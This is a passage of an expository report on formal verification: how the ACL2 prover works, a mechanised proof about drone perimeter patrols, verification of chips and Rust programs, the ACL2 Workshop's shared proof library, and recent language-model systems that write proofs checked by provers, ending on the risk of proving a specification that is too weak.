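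This overlap gives the organisers first-hand knowledge, especially of failures. Farrell, Ferrando and Dixon, for example, helped uncover the weakness of the debris-removal gripper and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But when the survey, the calls for papers and the roadmap agree on the main challenges, that is largely one group repeating its own view. The organisers are also judging their own work when they describe FMAS and AREA as leading workshops, so readers need outside evidence to test that description.

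## How the ACL2 prover works and what it has proved

ACL2, the theorem prover that gives the other workshop its name, stands for "A Computational Logic for Applicative Common Lisp". Common Lisp is a programming language, and *applicative* programs compute by applying functions to values, without altering stored data. Matt Kaufmann and J Strother Moore maintain the prover at the University of Texas at Austin. It descends from provers that Moore and Robert Boyer began writing in the early 1970s. *A Theorem-Prover for Recursive Functions* (Boyer and Moore, 1979) documents one of these for users. *ACL2 Version 8.7* (Kaufmann and Moore, 2026) notes that the developers of this family of provers received the 2005 Software System Award of the ACM, the main association of computer scientists.

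### Programs that are also formulas

An ACL2 user describes a system by defining functions. Many of them are *recursive*, meaning that they call themselves. The standard example, app, joins two lists:

- app(x, y) = y, if x is empty
- app(x, y) = first(x) · app(rest(x), y), otherwise

Here first(x) is the first item of x, rest(x) is x without that item, and the dot puts an item at the front of a list. The definition is also a Lisp program, so the user can run it. Given (1 2 3) and (4 5), it returns (1 2 3 4 5).

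A guided tour on the ACL2 website models a small processor as a function that takes the machine's state and a number of steps and returns the new state. If the user sets it up to multiply 5 by 7 and runs it for 29 steps, the answer is 35. If the second number is an unknown y, the prover simplifies the answer to y + y + y + y + y. The user can then prove that the program correctly multiplies any two natural numbers.

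Engineers can run the model on the same tests as the real design before proving anything about it. This helps catch mismatches that can arise when somebody rewrites code by hand for a verifier, as the debris-removal team did. However, the language suits digital systems better than physical motion. Standard ACL2 has whole numbers and fractions but no irrational numbers such as √2, and nothing like the differential equations in KeYmaera X.

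### Why every function has to stop

ACL2 normally accepts a recursive definition only after proving that the function stops on every input. If it accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1, and a user could then prove anything, including that a robot never hits a wall. ACL2's *About the Admission of Recursive Definitions* gives a similar example, a function that equals its own negation.

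To show that a function stops, the prover needs a *measure*, a quantity that shrinks at every recursive call and cannot shrink forever. For app, the size of x works because rest(x) is always smaller than x. The prover finds simple measures automatically, and users supply the harder ones.

Requiring a measure for recursive definitions is stricter than necessary for consistency. For example, f(n) = f(n) never terminates, but it introduces no contradiction because every function satisfies it. The requirement is still a safe test, and the same measure also justifies proofs by induction.

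### A proof attempt, step by step

ACL2's users call its proof procedure the *waterfall*. ACL2's *HINTS-AND-THE-WATERFALL* describes how each goal enters at the top and passes through a fixed series of processes. A process may prove the goal or replace it with new ones, which start again at the top. A goal that no process can change goes into a pool for induction.

Apart from any hints from the user, simplification comes first. It replaces expressions with equal ones, using definitions and theorems that ACL2 has already proved. Consider the claim that app is *associative*, so that it makes no difference which two of three lists the user joins first:

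app(app(a, b), c) = app(a, app(b, c))

For the lists (1 2), (3 4) and (5 6), both sides equal (1 2 3 4 5 6), but this is only one of infinitely many cases. Simplification alone makes no progress because the list a may or may not be empty.

ACL2 then chooses an induction based on how the functions take their inputs apart. Both app(a, b) and app(a, app(b, c)) take a apart, while app(b, c) takes b apart. Induction on b is a poor choice because app(a, b) leaves b whole as it works through a. ACL2 therefore inducts on a, which produces two goals.

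In the *base case*, a is empty. Then app(a, b) is just b, and both sides equal app(b, c).

In the *induction step*, a is not empty, and the prover may assume the claim for the shorter list rest(a):

app(app(rest(a), b), c) = app(rest(a), app(b, c))

Applying the definition of app turns the left side of the original claim into first(a) · app(app(rest(a), b), c) and the right side into first(a) · app(rest(a), app(b, c)). These are equal by the assumption, so the proof is complete.

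Harder proofs use the processes between simplification and induction. Let rev reverse a list by reversing the rest of it and putting the first item at the end:

rev(x) = app(rev(rest(x)), list(first(x)))

Here list(h) is the list whose only item is h, and reversing an empty list leaves it empty. To prove that reversing a list twice restores it, ACL2 begins an induction on x. It may assume rev(rev(rest(x))) = rest(x), and simplification leaves this goal:

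rev(app(rev(rest(x)), list(first(x)))) = x

The next four processes transform it:

- *Destructor elimination* replaces x with h · t, so that first(x) becomes h and rest(x) becomes t.
- *Fertilisation* uses the assumption, now rev(rev(t)) = t, to replace t on the right-hand side with rev(rev(t)).
- *Generalisation* replaces rev(t), which now occurs on both sides, with a new variable r.
- *Elimination of irrelevance* drops conditions that no longer seem to matter, such as one about t.

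The goal is now rev(app(r, list(h))) = h · rev(r), which ACL2 can prove by a second induction, on r. Generalisation is risky because the new goal is stronger than the old one and may be false even if the old one is true. The prover then fails to prove a true theorem, but it does not accept a false one.

### Steering with lemmas

Once ACL2 has proved that app is associative, it stores the theorem as a *rewrite rule* and then replaces any expression of the form app(app(x, y), z) with app(x, app(y, z)). It can therefore prove without induction that two ways of grouping seven lists are equal, because both sides simplify to the same expression. If a user also stored the reverse rule, the prover could loop endlessly.

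Users guide the prover mainly by choosing which theorems it proves first. For example, rev is slow because it works through the reversed part again for every item, which takes about 500,000 steps for a list of 1,000. A faster program moves the items one at a time onto a second list:

- fast(x, y) = y, if x is empty
- fast(x, y) = fast(rest(x), first(x) · y), otherwise

Suppose a user wants to prove that fast(x, empty) = rev(x). Induction on x supplies an assumption about fast(rest(x), empty), but the goal contains fast(rest(x), list(first(x))), whose second list is no longer empty. The assumption does not apply. ACL2 prints goals on which it gets stuck as *key checkpoints*, and from this one the user can see that the claim has to cover any second list:

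fast(x, y) = app(rev(x), y)

ACL2 can prove this lemma by induction, using the rule that app is associative. The original claim follows by setting y to the empty list, once ACL2 also has the fact that appending an empty list to rev(x) leaves it unchanged.

ACL2's *How the theorem prover works* recommends this cycle of failure, checkpoint and lemma, but warns that it does not work for every theorem. If the checkpoints seem unrelated to why the theorem is true, the user probably has to plan the proof first. The guided tour estimates that a computer science or mathematics graduate with some experience in formal methods and Lisp will need several months to become effective.

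### What the user has to trust

ACL2 has no small core like KeYmaera X's, so its users have to trust the whole prover and the Lisp system that runs it. The prover had roughly 200,000 lines of code by the late 2000s. Jared Davis, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas, built a similar prover called Milawa to show that users could trust much less code. A core of about 1,500 lines checks Milawa's proofs, and Davis used it to prove that the prover's more powerful proof methods accept only theorems.

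ACL2 users save their definitions and theorems in files called *books*. ACL2 certifies a book by checking its proofs, and other users can then load it without checking them again. According to ACL2's *Custom-certify-book-commands*, the prover by default refuses to certify a book that skips a proof, adds an axiom or uses a *trust tag*, which unlocks features that could make the logic unsound. Users can lift these restrictions, but the certificate then records that the book is less trustworthy. The ACL2 manual adds that the prover may not detect a forged certificate or a book that was changed after certification. Anyone relying on an important result should therefore recertify the books on their own computer.

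### Drones that share a patrol

One ACL2 proof directly concerns autonomous vehicles. It is about DPSS, a protocol that lets several drones divide the work of watching a long perimeter, such as the edge of a forest fire, without a central controller. Kingston, Beard and Holt proposed it in *Decentralized Perimeter Surveillance Using a Team of UAVs* (2008). The protocol treats the perimeter as a straight line. All the drones fly along it at the same speed and can exchange information only when they meet. The aim is for each drone to patrol its own equal segment and to reach each endpoint it shares with a neighbour at the same moment as that neighbour.

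Each drone estimates where the two ends of the line are and how many drones are on either side of itself. It keeps flying in the same direction until it reaches an end or meets a neighbour. At an end, it corrects its estimates for that side and turns round. When two drones meet, they share their information, calculate the boundary between their segments, fly there together and separate.

For example, three drones on a 3-kilometre line should patrol 1 kilometre each. If drones 1 and 2 meet at the 1.8-kilometre mark and have correct estimates, they fly left together to the 1-kilometre mark. Drone 1 then continues left and drone 2 turns back to the right.

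The protocol has two versions. Algorithm A assumes that every drone starts with correct estimates. Algorithm B allows wrong estimates, which can arise when the fire spreads or a drone lands to refuel. Let T be the time a single drone needs to fly the whole line. Kingston and colleagues argued that under Algorithm B all the estimates become correct within 3T and the drones settle into the ideal pattern within another 2T, for a total of 5T. This limit matters because every change to the fire or the fleet starts the process again.

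Their argument relied on what they took to be the worst starting positions. Extensive simulations supported it, and the paper had almost 200 citations by 2019, when Jennifer Davis, Laura Humphrey and Kingston himself checked the claims with a model checker called AGREE. For three drones under Algorithm B, AGREE found a run in which the estimates took 3.01T to become correct. Other runs took as long as 3.5T. The original argument had allowed for drones that turn back just short of one end of the line, because of a wrong estimate, and so never learn where that end is. In the 3.01T run, drone 2 does this at both ends.

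The overall limit of 5T held for three drones, which always settled within 4⅓T. To make the search feasible, though, the team had to assume that no drone ever estimated more than 20 others on either side. For Algorithm A, the checker confirmed the limit of 2T for up to six drones, but checking six took about 20 days on a 40-core computer. Checking one fleet size at a time could never cover every possible size.

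### A proof for any number of drones

Avigad and van Doorn (2020), in *Progress on a perimeter surveillance problem*, proved by hand that n drones under Algorithm A settle within (2 − 1/n)T. They first showed that every pair of neighbours meets within T. At worst, the drones start side by side and fly apart to opposite ends of the line. By the time they meet, they have together flown at most two lengths of the line, or one length each.

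From then on, the drones settle one after another, starting from the left. Drone 1 can never stray left of its segment, because the line ends there. Suppose it separates from drone 2 at their shared boundary. Drone 1 flies to the end of the line and comes straight back. Drone 2 flies right and turns only at the far boundary of its segment or beyond it, so it takes at least as long to return. The two therefore meet at their shared boundary or to the right of it, and fly back to it together if necessary. This repeats forever, so drone 2 never strays left of its segment again.

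The same reasoning then applies to drones 2 and 3, and so on along the line. Each of these n − 1 steps takes at most T/n, the time needed to fly one segment. A mirror-image argument, covering the same period, shows that no drone strays to the right. The total is:

T + (n − 1)T/n = (2 − 1/n)T

For three drones flying 1 kilometre a minute along the 3-kilometre line, this limit is 5 minutes. It cannot be lowered. If all three start close to the left end and fly right, drone 3 turns at the far end after about 3 minutes and quickly meets the others. They fly left together, and drones 1 and 2 reach their shared boundary about 2 minutes later.

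Avigad and van Doorn found this proof by simplifying a longer one, and then discovered that the longer one was wrong. Two arguments about the same protocol had now failed, so there was good reason to check the third by computer. Greve, Davis and Humphrey (2022) did so in ACL2 in *A Mechanized Proof of Bounded Convergence Time*. Their theorem covers any number of drones and a line of any length. They write the limit as 2T − 1 because their unit of time is the time needed to fly one segment. From then on, each drone returns to the same place every two units.

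Translating the hand proof meant restating its main ideas. Avigad and van Doorn define whether two drones "have met" by their history, and whether a drone is "synchronised" by everything it will do. Greve and colleagues needed conditions on the present moment that stay true once true, like the invariant for the braking car. For a drone that no longer strays left, they require that the midpoint between it and its left neighbour never lie to the left of their shared boundary. The midpoint matters because two drones flying towards each other at the same speed meet there. They also require the neighbour to be flying right if the drone is flying left and is not beside it.

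The team also had to supply facts that are obvious from a picture, such as that drone 1 is never to the right of drone 2. They wrote a tool that found places where a lemma might help and filled in its variables, which it did 1,353 times. The finished work has about 11,000 lines, and a laptop can check it in half an hour. That is much less computer time than the model checker needed for six drones, but it excludes the time people spent finding the lemmas.

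The theorem still depends on an unproved condition, that the simulation always finishes. The ACL2 model jumps from each event, such as a meeting, to the next. In principle, infinitely many events could occur within one minute, and the simulation would never reach the end of it. ACL2 would normally reject such a function until someone proved that it stops, but Greve and colleagues used a tool that postpones this proof. If the simulation failed to finish on even one input, the condition would be false and the theorem would establish nothing.

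They expect the condition to hold, but thought a proof would be tedious and reveal little about the drones. Avigad and van Doorn give a short argument for it. If infinitely many events crowded together before some moment, every drone would have to turn infinitely often just before that moment. But the drones cannot all be close to their neighbours while the outermost two are also close to opposite ends of the line, so at least one must fly too far to turn more than once. The argument is convincing, but it is another hand proof, and the project was meant to avoid relying on hand proofs.

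The theorem also assumes equal speeds, instant turns and perfect detection of the ends of the line. If drone 2 flew more slowly than drone 1, drone 1 would sometimes reach their boundary first and fly past it, which the theorem rules out. A more serious limitation is that a patrol around a spreading fire needs Algorithm B. Avigad and van Doorn found starting positions from which n drones take almost (5 − 3/n)T to settle under it. This is below the original 5T, but neither team proved a limit for every number of drones.

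### Chips and Rust programs

Most ACL2 users work on problems less closely related to robots. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor made mistakes in division, such as computing 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel set aside $475 million for replacements. Testing cannot rule out such errors, because a common number format has 2⁵² possible fractional parts, and trying every pair at a billion divisions a second would take more than 600 trillion years.

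The following year, Moore, Kaufmann and Tom Lynch, an engineer at Intel's rival AMD, used ACL2 to prove that the division program in AMD's K5 processor always returns the correctly rounded answer. David Russinoff then verified floating-point circuits for AMD's Athlon processor and found faults that the company's tests had missed. He later did similar work at Arm, whose designs are in most mobile phones. Arm engineers write a model of the circuit in a restricted form of C++, and a commercial tool checks that the model and the circuit agree. Another program translates the model into ACL2 for the proof. The result therefore depends on both tools as well as ACL2.

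Centaur Technology, a designer of PC processors, used ACL2 routinely for years. *Industrial-Strength Documentation for ACL2* (Davis and Kaufmann, 2014) notes that industrial projects can add hundreds of thousands of lines to the existing libraries. More recently, Mertcan Temel, Anna Slobodova and Warren Hunt developed an automatic method for verifying multiplier circuits, a task that had long been difficult for automatic tools.

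David Hardin of Collins Aerospace has extended Russinoff's approach to software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. Hardin created a subset called Restricted Algorithmic Rust and a tool that translates it into the restricted C++, which the existing translator then converts to ACL2. At the 2023 workshop, he presented a verified list structure that lets a program remove an item and quickly put it back in its old place. Memory safety alone would not guarantee this, because a program can put an item in the wrong place without causing a memory error. The proof covers only programs written in the subset, and it depends on both translations being correct.

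A robot depends on these layers for every calculation. The car in the section on physical motion divides v² by 2B to find its stopping distance, and the proof that it stops in time assumes that the chip and the program do this correctly. The Pentium's error in the example above would change a 10-metre stopping distance by only 0.6 millimetres. A fault in the program could cause a much larger error, for instance by using the speed from the previous journey.

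A verified chip still calculates with whatever numbers it receives. If the camera software places a pedestrian 40 metres away instead of 10, the chip will correctly calculate that a car needing 17.35 metres has room to accelerate. It would also run a badly designed planner exactly as written.

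## How the ACL2 Workshop maintains a shared body of proofs

Greve, Davis and Humphrey presented their drone patrol proof at the 2022 ACL2 Workshop, according to its programme. The workshop is the main meeting for users of the ACL2 prover. Like FMAS, it publishes refereed papers, but it also collects their proof files in a library, which its community maintains so that the proofs still work as the prover changes.

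### Twenty meetings since 1999

The first workshop took place in Austin, Texas, in March 1999. According to ACL2's list of past meetings, 11 of the 18 workshops before 2026 were in Austin, where Kaufmann and Moore worked at the University of Texas.

In 2010 the workshop merged with TPHOLs, a conference on proving theorems in *higher-order logic*, which allows statements about all functions or all properties. The merged meeting, in Edinburgh, was the first International Conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP). ITP continued, but the merger was for one year only, and ACL2's users held their own workshop again in 2011. Including the Edinburgh meeting, as the workshop's numbering does, they have met about every 17 and a half months on average, close to the 18 months that the organisers usually give.

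The organisers scheduled the twentieth ACL2 Workshop for 16 to 18 November 2026 at the headquarters of SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. It was to be the first in-person edition outside Austin since 2014. On 19 November the workshop's website still listed the proceedings as "To appear", so the 2025 papers are the latest published set.

### From a paper to the library

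Authors can submit regular papers of up to 16 pages or extended abstracts of up to three. If they describe work with the prover, they must also submit their proof scripts, usually ACL2 books, or briefly explain why scripts don't suit the paper or are already public. The books must pass certification on a recent version of ACL2, using either the authors' own instructions or a standard command that checks every file in a folder. Once the organisers accept a paper, its authors must add the books to the *Community Books*.

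The rule was looser in 2003, when the ACL2 Workshop's organisers called supporting files "quite useful" but left them optional. They already assumed, unless an author objected, that they could distribute the files and make small revisions to keep them working with new releases.

The Community Books are the standard open-source collection of ACL2 books, which users have been building since the early 1990s. According to ACL2's manual, they include tools for writing and debugging proofs as well as libraries of theorems. The community maintains the collection, and Kaufmann and Moore include it in every release of the prover.

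### One contribution, from submission to repair

*RV32I in ACL2* (Kwan, 2025) models a processor that follows RISC-V, an open *instruction set architecture*, which defines the instructions a processor executes and how programs encode them as bits. The modeled processor has 32 registers (one fixed at zero), a counter that holds the address of the current instruction, and 2³² bytes of memory. The model covers 37 basic instructions, such as adding two registers.

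Each instruction is a 32-bit number. In an addition, some bits identify the operation, and others give the two registers to add and the register for the result. Kwan wrote functions to encode and decode instructions and proved that decoding recovers every field. Keeping this bit-level work separate made the next theorems easier to prove. One is that if the counter points to an instruction to add registers i and j into register k, one step puts the sum in k and moves the counter forward by 4 bytes. The theorem excludes k = 0 because that register always holds zero. ACL2 proved these results about instructions automatically.

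Submissions for that year were due on 29 January (ACL2 Workshop, *19th International Workshop on the ACL2 Theorem Prover and Its Applications*). At least three committee members reviewed each one (Gamboa and Manolios, 2025, *Proceedings 19th International Workshop on the ACL2 Theorem Prover and Its Applications*). The rules do not specify whether reviewers must run the scripts themselves. Kwan gave a 20-minute talk in May, and the proceedings came out in July.

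A book added to the collection goes through another check. ACL2's *How to commit code to the books using direct push access* tells contributors to fetch the latest version of everything, rebuild the prover and run the full *regression*, which certifies the collection again from scratch and can reveal that a new file breaks someone else's proof. Contributors should also consider describing their changes in the release notes. The notes for version 8.0, for example, list the files from the 2017 workshop as a new library. Kwan's files were in the collection by February 2026, in time for version 8.7 on 20 March.

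On 27 February, Kaufmann edited one of Kwan's files and two others so that the regression would pass on a 32-bit version of CMUCL, one of the Lisp systems that can run ACL2 (Kaufmann and Coglio 2026, log entry *214ba4*). The log does not give the cause. A likely one is the size of the modelled memory, 2³² bytes, which is all that a 32-bit program can address. Without the edits, some users could no longer have checked Kwan's theorems, even though the theorems were still true.

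Changes to the prover can also break books. The prover and the books are in one repository, so a developer can update them together. Kaufmann (2025) did this in change *700177*, which altered central prover files, including the axioms file, along with books for processing C programs.

Kwan's proofs about encoding also use GL, a tool for proving facts about fixed-length strings of bits, which its developers presented at the 2011 workshop. The design draws on ACL2 models of other processors, including one from a 2023 workshop paper.

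### What the library adds to a paper

A reader of a certified book can have ACL2 repeat every step of the argument, rather than trusting that the author and reviewers checked it properly, as with an ordinary paper. The reader can also look up details that the text leaves unclear. Kwan's paper, for example, says that the code for an operation occupies "bits 0–7", which sounds like eight bits, but the program compares it with a seven-bit number. Readers can check the file to see which is right.

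Other people can also build on a book. In the volume edited by Gamboa and Manolios, David Russinoff proves the main properties of *determinants*, numbers used, among other things, to check whether a system of linear equations has exactly one solution. The classical definition for an n × n matrix adds up one term for every way of reordering n items, so the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix has six terms. The proofs rely on facts about reorderings that Russinoff had already proved in books on group theory.

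Reuse has limits, though. An earlier ACL2 library represented matrices in almost the same way as Russinoff's, but allowed only ACL2's own numbers as entries. He built a new library because he wanted theorems that would also cover matrices of polynomials. While Kwan was developing a model of RISC-V, the Kestrel Institute, a non-profit research organisation, was developing another that also covers 64-bit processors. At the 2025 workshop, Hunt and Slobodova (2025), in *The Strengths of ACL2 and Its Path to the Future*, passed on users' requests to merge some books and avoid duplicate work.

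Certification does not show that a model matches the real processor. Suppose Kwan had swapped the two input registers in both the encoder and the decoder. The two functions would still undo each other, so ACL2 would still prove the theorems about them. But given genuine RISC-V code for 7 − 5, the model would calculate 5 − 7. Yahya Sohail and Warren Hunt look for such mistakes in their ACL2 model of x86, the architecture of most PCs, by running it alongside another implementation, according to the ACL2 Workshop's 2025 abstracts. Their model is complete enough to boot Linux. Kwan does not report comparing his model with another implementation.

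### Unfinished work, news and business

Papers and extended abstracts must describe completed work. FMAS publishes early ideas as vision papers and research previews, but at the ACL2 Workshop speakers present them in *rump sessions*, with 15 minutes each and no published paper. In 2025, a student described learning ACL2, and Grant Jurgensen presented a partly finished library for storing sets efficiently. A version of this library was already in the Community Books, which accept work in progress.

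Two regular talks cover recent changes for users. In *What's New in the ACL2 System*, Kaufmann and Moore (2025) counted 211 items in the release notes for version 8.6, compared with 78 for the previous version. In *What's New in the Community Books Since the ACL2-2023 Workshop*, Coglio, Jurgensen and colleagues (2025) reported over 7,000 changes to the books in about 18 months, or roughly 13 a day, excluding those that only merge other people's work. The total is a better measure of activity than of new theorems, because one change can add a whole library or just correct a link. On 28 February 2026, for example, Coglio (2026) recorded several changes that only repaired references in the documentation.

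For 2026, the ACL2 Workshop's organisers planned a third day, which the 2025 programme did not have, for tutorials on ACL2 and its libraries. They also introduced a rule that authors should disclose, in a footnote or beside their names, if AI wrote substantial parts of a paper. Authors decide what counts as substantial. If AI did some of the work that the paper describes, they have to explain this in the text. ACL2 checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it cannot check the paper's prose or whether the definitions suit their purpose.

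The ACL2 Workshop ends its main programme with a business meeting. The 2025 agenda ranged from mailing lists to who should run the next workshop. A steering committee approves the organisers, place and date. Kaufmann and Moore have seats as the prover's developers, and the chairs of recent workshops fill the others in rotation. In 2025, two chairs from 2022 left, the two programme chairs from 2025 joined, and three chairs from 2023 stayed.

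### Who keeps it running

According to the agenda, 68 people from more than 30 organisations registered in 2025, 39 to attend in person and 29 online. Industry is much better represented than at FMAS. Twelve of the 25 members of the 2025 programme committee listed a company, including Arm, AMD and Amazon, compared with 3 of 40 on that year's FMAS committee.

The prover depends on far fewer people than the books do. ACL2's *developers-guide* states that only Kaufmann and Moore maintain it, although they sometimes review and include code by others. ACL2's acknowledgements name several such contributors from 2017 to 2019, "especially Sol Swords". Both maintainers have retired from the University of Texas but still work on ACL2. Even for the books, four of the eight people credited with the 2025 report worked at the Kestrel Institute. Kaufmann also repaired Kwan's file.

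Money is another concern. Hunt and Slobodova said that a company, ForrestHunt, had supported most maintenance, mainly with money from the chip designer Centaur Technology and later from Intel. They suggested that companies using ACL2 donate to its upkeep or set aside part of their contracts for it. They also reported that new engineers find ACL2's text-based interface unappealing, which limits the supply of skilled users. Teaching brings in some new users, with 28 trained at the University of Texas that semester and about as many at Northeastern University. In the abstract for their talk, they asked how ACL2 should be maintained after its authors retire, and even whether there should be another workshop.

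One proposal at the business meeting was to explore creating an ACL2 Foundation, modelled on the organisations behind seL4 and the provers Rocq and Lean. It could eventually run the workshops, look after the website and testing, accept donations and pay for work on the prover. Seven people, including Coglio, Manolios and Swords, had expressed strong support and interest in taking part. The agenda gave no budget or timetable.

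A foundation would let companies contribute money, but finding people who understand the prover may be harder than raising it. Users have to trust all of ACL2's code, so a new maintainer's error could let it accept a false theorem. If maintenance stopped, existing proofs would remain valid, and users could still check them with an old copy of ACL2 and a compatible Lisp system. However, it would gradually become harder to run that copy on new computers or combine old books with new ones.

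### What the 2025 papers were about

The 2025 proceedings contain 11 papers, counting extended abstracts:

| Subject | Papers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | Linear algebra, in two parts; a theorem on comparing the sizes of sets |
| Processors and circuits | 2 | RISC-V instructions; the adders inside multiplier circuits |
| Blockchain languages | 1 | Yul, which compilers use in translating programs for the Ethereum blockchain |
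| Network protocols | 1 | Floodsub, which passes messages between computers |
| The prover and its tools | 4 | Floating-point arithmetic; data that programs can change in place; a link to the solver Z3; Python's types |

None of the papers is about a robot, a vehicle or a learned controller. Those most relevant to autonomous systems deal with the underlying layers that such systems run on. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (Manjrekar, 2025) builds on the shared library that Russinoff and others wrote for verifying arithmetic circuits. This work is not specific to autonomous systems, since phones and laptops need to multiply numbers as well as robots.

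*A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (Coglio and McCarthy, 2025) addresses whether rewriting a program changes what it does, a question that matters for any software. But its theorems are about Yul, so they cannot be applied to a robot program in C++.

In *A Formalization of the Correctness of the Floodsub Protocol*, Kumar and Manolios (2025) model a network in which computers forward messages to one another, and prove that it refines a simpler one in which messages are broadcast. Programs in the Robot Operating System also exchange messages by topic, but they use different protocols, so the theorem does not apply to them.

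The ACL2 Workshop usually covers chips, arithmetic and software tools, though it can include work on autonomous systems, such as the drone patrol proof. Its usual work helps a particular robot only if the robot's makers use the verified designs or apply the models to their own software.

For example, a carmaker could try to prove that its braking program, once compiled for a RISC-V chip, correctly calculates the stopping distance v²/2B. Kwan's model covers only the base instructions, which can add and shift numbers but can't multiply or divide them directly. The carmaker would have to build multiplication and division from simpler operations or use the Kestrel model, which includes instructions for both.

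## Language models as writers of proofs and specifications

In the past, the carmaker at the end of the last section would have hired specialists to prove its braking program correct. Large language models, which learn to produce text and code from examples, can now write many such proofs. The models still make mistakes, so engineers use a separate program to check the proofs.

### Proposing and checking

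The engineer first settles the theorem to be proved. The model then proposes a proof, and a proof checker verifies each step. If a step fails, the checker returns an error message, often with a list of what remains to be proved. The model uses this feedback to try again, and the process repeats until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof has a 5 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one valid proof in 100 attempts is then 99.4 per cent. The invalid attempts do no harm because the proof checker rejects them. Without a checker, someone would have to find the few valid proofs among 100 plausible ones.

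Proofs written by an unreliable model can be trusted only if the checker is sound. A flaw in the checker matters more with a model than with human authors, because a model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to hit on it. Lean, the prover used in most of the recent work, has a small trusted kernel, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. ACL2 users, by contrast, have to trust the whole prover.

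Some systems check single steps instead of whole proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) applies this method to theorems about the seL4 kernel in the prover Isabelle. A model suggests the next step, Isabelle carries it out, and other tools discard the resulting proof state if it has a counterexample or repeats an earlier state. The search then continues from the states the model rates as most likely.

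The kind of feedback a verification tool gives also matters. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an AI agent wrote and verified the core of a RISC-V interpreter in the prover Rocq within 30 minutes, while a matching attempt in Dafny ran out of time. Rocq showed the agent exactly what remained to be proved, whereas Dafny's automatic solver often timed out. This single comparison is weak evidence about the two languages in general.

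### A year of benchmarks

Many tools verify a program by turning it into *verification conditions*, formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel. A loop reads text two characters at a time, and the engineer has to show that its position p never falls behind the start s. This is obvious, because if s ≤ p, then s ≤ p + 2. But the tool's formula also describes memory, pointers and the sizes of integers, so even a simplified version runs to more than 20 lines. Zhao and colleagues' agent reads the original program to work out which helper lemmas would connect this simple argument to the long formula.

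Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, collected 600 verification conditions. Half came from C projects, including 16 from the mathematics library of Paparazzi, a drone autopilot. The researchers made the problems harder by removing hints that engineers had written for automatic provers. In January 2026, language models did worse than Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls conventional automatic provers. More than 24 per cent of the models' Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors, and others cited lemmas that did not exist.

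By October the results were very different. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tested cheaper models on the first 300 problems, in ordinary coding agents and in the team's own system, CoCo-Prover. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tested EasyProver, which runs Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training, on all 600. EasyProver's agents can pass lemmas to other agents, and the hardest proofs in the study used more than 300 agents.

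| Date | System | Prover | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, eight attempts | Lean | 3.0% |
| January | Minilang, eight attempts | Isabelle | 11.5% |
| January | Sledgehammer, no language model | Isabelle | 18.0% |
| October | Gemini 3.5 Flash, ordinary coding agent | Lean | 79.7% of 300 |
| October | DeepSeek V4 Flash with CoCo-Prover | Lean | 95.0% of 300 |
| October | Fable 5 with EasyProver | Lean | 99.5% |

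Better models explain only part of the gain. In January each attempt was a single reply, while the October agents could read Lean's errors and try again. Proofs have also become cheap. CoCo-Prover with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 285 problems for $116, or about 41 cents each.

Nine of EasyProver's 597 solutions prove that a formula was false. Xu and colleagues took every formula from a verified project, so all should have been true, but they had warned that translation bugs might make some unprovable.

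The best systems still fail on many harder problems. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated them into Lean and generated statements about them. Proving these statements means dealing with details such as arithmetic overflow. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7 per cent), with 30 minutes for each. Some of the unproved statements may be false, because a model wrote them.

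Whole projects are harder than single functions because their proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications. When agents had to write both the code and the proofs, the best one completed 27 projects, and ten projects were not completed by any agent. The agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building shared lemmas. Yao and colleagues' system, which tracks shared lemmas, completed 26 projects with Gemini 3.5 Flash when given the code. An ordinary coding agent with the same model completed three.

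People can achieve much more by directing the agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. The two researchers planned the approach and helped design the specifications, but they did not have to read the proofs. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

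Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem covers what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of the listed errors. This is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. They ran xv6 to check that it does print something.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. Its first verified version took about three person-years. One expert directing AI agents moved the core of a later version, with about 149,000 lines of Rocq, to Lean in six weeks. This was easier than starting from nothing because the agents had the original proofs to follow.

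Formal proofs in mathematics can also now be very large. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem. It cannot tell whether the theorem is what the engineer meant.

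Suppose a robot sorts the distances to nearby obstacles and brakes if the first is too small. An engineer specifies the sorting routine by requiring that each item in the output be no greater than the next. Given (3, 1, 2), the routine should return (1, 2, 3). But a routine that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, and the proof takes one line, because an empty list has no items out of order. A robot using that routine would have no distances to check, so it would never brake for an obstacle.

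Requiring the output to have the same length as the input does not fix this, because the routine could return (0, 0, 0). If every output item must also occur in the input, it could return (3, 3, 3), which hides the obstacle 1 metre away. The specification has to say that every value occurs equally often in both lists:

count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every value v

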